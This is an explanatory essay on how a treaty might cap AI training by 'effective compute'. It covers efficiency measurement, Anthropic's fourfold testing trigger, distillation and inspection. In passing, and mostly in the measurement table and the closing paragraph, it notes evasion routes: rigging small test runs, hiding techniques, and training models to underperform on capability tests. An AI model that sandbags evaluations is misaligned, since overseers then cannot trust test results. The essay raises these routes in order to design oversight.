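Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A cap on raw compute would allow the run. But under a cap on effective compute, if the developer's method is five times as efficient as the reference method, the run counts as 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the cap. The developer would have to cut the run to 2 × 10^23 FLOP of raw compute.

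An effective-compute cap works like a raw-compute cap that falls automatically, and only for developers who use better methods. Governments wouldn't have to forecast algorithmic progress or vote on each cut. Developers' incentives would also change, because better algorithms would make a model cheaper to train but no stronger.

Capping effective compute does not solve the problem of hidden chips. Once methods are 100 times as efficient as the reference, the largest legal run is only 10^22 FLOP, and enforcement fails just as it does with a falling raw cap. The other difficulty is that someone has to estimate A.

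### Three ways to measure efficiency

Inspectors could measure A with small training runs. The developer trains a series of models with the new method, for example at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, and inspectors compare their losses with a scaling curve for the reference method. If the reference method needs 5 × 10^21 FLOP to reach the loss that the new method reaches at 10^21, then A is 5. The series takes about a thousandth of the compute of a run at the cap, and inspectors learn A before the main run starts.

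The measurement has to be very precise, because loss falls slowly as compute rises. If both methods' curves have the same slope:

A = (excess loss of the reference method / excess loss of the new method)^(1/α)

Excess loss is the loss above the unavoidable minimum, and α describes how steeply it falls as training compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues measured an α of 0.093 for Transformers. At that α, a method that lowers excess loss by 10 percent with the same compute has an A of about 3.1, and a 5 percent error in the excess loss changes A by a factor of about 1.7.

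A developer could cheat by choosing poor settings for the small runs and good ones for the main run. Inspectors could catch this by predicting the main run's loss from the small runs, and could pause the main run if its loss fell much faster than predicted.

A published table of credits would be simpler. An agency would test known techniques and give each a factor, and developers would multiply the factors for the techniques they use. But techniques partly duplicate one another, so multiplying their factors would have overstated A by a factor of 2.7 for the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested. The agency would also have to choose between conflicting studies, since estimates of the factor for mixture-of-experts models range from 2 to 20.

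AI research assistants would make such a table harder to maintain. If twenty changes each save 5 percent of the compute, training becomes 2.8 times as efficient, but most of the changes would be too small for an agency to test separately. A developer could also leave a new technique off its declaration or present it as a variant of an old one.

The third option is to estimate A from benchmark scores. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model gains about 6.5 points when the natural logarithm of its effective compute rises by 1. If a model scores 10 points more than the reference method would achieve with the same raw compute, A is e^(10/6.5), or about 4.7.

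The result depends heavily on the assumed slope. Ho, Denain and colleagues got yearly improvement factors of 4 and 20 from two different Llama slopes. A run of 10^23 FLOP with one year's improvement would count as 4 × 10^23 FLOP with the first factor, which would be legal, but as 2 × 10^24 FLOP with the second, which would exceed the cap.

| Method | What the developer discloses | Works before training | Main way to cheat |
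|---|---|---|---|
| Small runs on a scaling curve | Code, data and settings | Yes | Use poor settings in the small runs |
| Table of credits | A list of techniques, and code to check it against | Yes | Omit or disguise a technique |
| Benchmark index | The trained model and its raw compute | No | Make the model score badly on purpose |

Heim and Koessler point out that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the performance measure used to calculate it. If that measure is loss, effective compute has the same weakness as raw compute, because loss is a poor guide to what a model can do. If it is a benchmark, a limit on effective compute is a capability limit in different units, and governments might as well limit the benchmark scores directly.

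In a rough 2024 comparison of metrics, Heim and Koessler expected effective compute to need fewer updates than raw compute, but rated it easier to evade and harder for outsiders to check. They recommended that regulators not use it yet, though they considered it highly promising for research.

### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

The best-known use of effective compute is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) defined it as roughly the compute needed to train a model without improvements in pre-training or fine-tuning techniques. The company planned to track it through measures such as loss on a test set. It promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It also promised to test every three months to catch improvements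 in fine-tuning and tools.

Anthropic also wanted a safety buffer, so that its tests would give a warning while a model was still a factor of 6 in effective compute below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided a warning at one test would still be a factor of 1.5 below that level at the next.

The buffer was hard to implement. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. That month, it dropped the sixfold figure from the policy and extended the three-month interval to six months.

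Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger, which by then meant an improvement on relevant tasks as large as the baseline model would gain from four times the training compute. Anthropic planned to average results across areas such as coding and science, but called the choice of method an open research question. It had no measure for improvements from fine-tuning and better prompting, so it counted the months over which they accumulated.

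The 2025 version also contained something close to a real cap. Anthropic promised that if a model needed stronger security than the company could provide, it would not train another model with equal or greater effective compute until that security was in place. It would monitor each new model during pre-training and pause if the model caught up with the earlier one.

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for version 3.0 in February. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those already analysed. The July revision of the policy mentions the fourfold trigger only in its history of earlier versions, but still uses effective compute in an example. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold, effective compute grows ninefold,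 and twice that rate of progress would mean growth of about 81-fold in the same time.

A company can run such a trigger more easily than governments can run a treaty limit. Anthropic has its own code, data and earlier models, so it can compare new methods with old ones without showing them to outsiders. If it measures effective compute badly, it tests a model somewhat too early or too late. The same error under a treaty could ban a harmless model or allow a dangerous one. Anthropic could also change its definition of effective compute whenever it found a better one, while a treaty's parties would have to agree on each change, knowing which of their companies would gain.

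Even a voluntary trigger led to disagreement. In the forum discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic objected that the company had promised only to check "routinely" whether a model had reached the trigger, and an employee who had worked on the policy disputed the criticism. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the company's newer risk reports as a welcome gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

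### One method, several factors

The formula A × C works best when a method saves the same share of compute in every run. Many don't, and the Transformer's advantage over older networks is the clearest case. Suppose a new method has an A of 2 in a run of 10^21 FLOP and 10 in a run of 10^24, and that A rises smoothly in between. The largest legal run under an effective cap of 10^24 FLOP then depends on which value the treaty uses:

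| Value of A | Largest legal run |
|---|---|
| Measured at 10^21 FLOP (A = 2) | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| At the size of the planned run (A = 6.5) | 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| At 10^24 FLOP (A = 10) | 1 × 10^23 FLOP |

The middle row is the correct one, but inspectors can't measure A at that size without doing the run. They would have to extrapolate from small models, and small errors in the slope grow quickly over two or more orders of magnitude. If they simply used the small-run value, a developer could legally train a model with more than four times the intended effective compute. (At 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the method's true A is 8.5.)

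Better data may cause the opposite error. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text helps small models more than large ones. If so, a small-run test would overstate A and force developers to train less than the treaty intended. Inspectors therefore couldn't fix the problem by adding the same safety margin to every measurement.

A also differs between skills. If a method is five times as efficient for coding but no better for anything else, and coding has a weight of one fifth in the average, the overall A is only about 1.4. Yet coding is one of the skills that matter most for automating AI research. A treaty could instead use the highest A among the skills that governments consider dangerous. Developers whose models specialize in harmless skills would have little reason to object, but a company could lose most of its compute allowance because of progress in a single skill.

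### What the count misses

Some of the largest gains come from sources that neither a count of operations nor a test of the training algorithm would detect. Better data is one, and a table of credits for algorithms would miss most of the gain from it. Heim and Koessler note that data quality has no objective or standard measure, so governments can't easily add credits for it. Small test runs would capture some of the gain if they used the same data as the main run.

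Distillation is harder to deal with. The EU's AI Act suggests counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but that is small compared with the compute used to train the teacher model. A teacher with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). If the teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train, the count would include only 0.2 percent of its training compute.

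Aguirre's rule adds the compute used to train a teacher model to the total for any student distilled from it. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, this would ban every model distilled from one trained above the cap, however weak the student. The rule is blunt but much easier to apply than measuring how much the student learned from the teacher. Inspectors would still have to find out where the training text came from, and a growing share of web text comes from AI models.

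A cap also has to specify whether post-training counts. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for leaving it out, because scaling laws described only pre-training, fine-tuning added little compute (14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and other companies often fine-tune a model many times after its release. The second reason doesn't hold for an effective-compute cap, which is meant to count the gain in capability, because that gain can be much larger than the added compute would suggest.

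Fine-tuning by other companies is still a serious problem. A model could be legal when its developer releases it and exceed the cap after a customer fine-tunes it. California legislators tried to deal with this in a 2024 AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed. The bill had a separate threshold for fine-tuned versions of large models, at 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of more than $10 million (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, 2025). That compute threshold is 300 times the further training that the MIRI draft allows for older models. A treaty could instead leave room for post-training in advance. If post-training might multiply effective compute by 20, the limit on a model before post-training would be a twentieth of the cap.

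A count of effective compute has no natural way to include the reasoning a model does when it is used. The same model scores higher when it reasons longer on each question, so its effective compute depends on how long it reasons. Inspectors could test every model with the same fixed amount of reasoning, but developers would then have a reason to build models that improve mainly when they reason for longer than the test allows. A government with a large data centre could also let a model reason for far longer than any standard test would.

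*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several of these gaps, covering fine-tuning, the reuse and expansion of existing models, and extra computation at inference. It focuses on thresholds that trigger reporting and testing. A ban would give developers a much stronger reason to use the same techniques.

### Checking the number without spreading the method

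Inspectors need either the code and data or the trained model to check algorithmic efficiency (A), but not to check raw compute. Heim and Koessler warn that even publishing the result could expose a company's algorithmic progress and intensify competition. If a company reported 10^23 FLOP of raw compute and 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, its rivals would learn that a tenfold improvement was possible.

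The MIRI draft also lets American and Chinese inspectors see each other's code, but only for runs with approved methods, which should contain few valuable secrets. A cap on effective compute allows new methods, so inspectors would see the ones that companies most want to hide. If an inspector leaked a method, it would hurt the company, and someone with hidden chips could use the method to train a stronger model. The inspections could therefore help people get around the cap.

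A sealed test facility could reduce this risk. The developer would load its code and data, the facility would train the small models, and the inspectors would receive only the value of A and a digital fingerprint of the code. They could later check that the main run used code with the same fingerprint. Both governments would have to trust the facility's hardware and software and settle any disputes about the result without looking inside the facility.

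Governments can't yet verify even raw compute with on-chip meters. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults and wouldn't resist tampering by a determined owner. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. Even then, it would measure only raw compute (C), not how efficiently a training method used it.

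### Combining a raw cap with other limits

Governments could cap effective compute in addition to raw compute. A run would be legal only if both its raw compute, C, and its effective compute, A × C, were below 10^24 FLOP. A developer who hid an efficient method would still be bound by the raw cap, so cheating and measurement errors couldn't make the rule weaker than a raw cap alone. They could still make it unfair, and governments would have to decide whether the added protection was worth the disputes and the exposure of trade secrets.

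A raw cap with a technique whitelist holds A roughly constant, so counting operations is enough. Recognising an unlisted method is also easier than deciding whether it is 4 or 7 times as efficient as another. However, developers can't use a new method even if they are willing to make the run smaller. That is a small loss if the treaty is meant to halt progress, but if it is meant to allow useful new models up to a certain capability, an effective cap would be more flexible, provided anyone could measure effective compute reliably.

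Some alternatives define the limit relative to the leading models. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold that tracks the largest amount of compute used to train any model, or a tenth of that amount. This works for deciding which companies must report to a regulator. They also see an argument for raising such thresholds as methods improve, because otherwise a growing number of small firms and academics would have to comply.

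A ban can't define its limit as a fraction of the largest training run. If the limit is a tenth of the largest run ever, it stays fixed once larger runs are illegal, so better methods erode it like any fixed cap. If it is a tenth of the largest run in the previous year, it falls tenfold every year whether or not methods have improved. Governments could instead forbid any new model from surpassing a particular existing one, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did in some circumstances. That would limit capability rather than compute, so inspectors would need to test models to enforce it.

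Many researchers have favoured combining compute with such tests. According to Heim and Koessler, Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a questionable proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. They replied that compute should be used only as a first filter, followed by tests. Pistillo and colleagues took a similar position in 2025 and added that any threshold needs a procedure for updating it. Filtering by compute and then testing answers Hooker's objection for a reporting rule, where a model that crosses the threshold faces more scrutiny. Under a cap, however, the danger is a model that stays below the threshold, so tests would have to cover legal runs too.

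Anthropic's original schedule suggests how to do that. The method normally stays the same within a single run, so quadrupling raw compute raises effective compute about fourfold, or somewhat more if the method works better at scale. Inspectors could therefore space their tests by raw compute, without knowing A. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, they would test the partly trained model at about 1.6 × 10^22, 6.3 × 10^22 and 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and again at the end. If the model came too close to a dangerous capability, they would stop the run, however few operations it had used.

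A partly trained model may do worse on tests because it hasn't been through post-training. Anthropic planned to fine-tune such models before testing them, which makes each test slower and more expensive. In 2025 the company aimed to finish a full assessment in about a month, whereas a laboratory with 10,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. Either training would stop for weeks at a time, or inspectors would use quick tests first and run thorough ones only on models with worrying results. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the tests, so inspectors would have to check the training code and data for signs of this.
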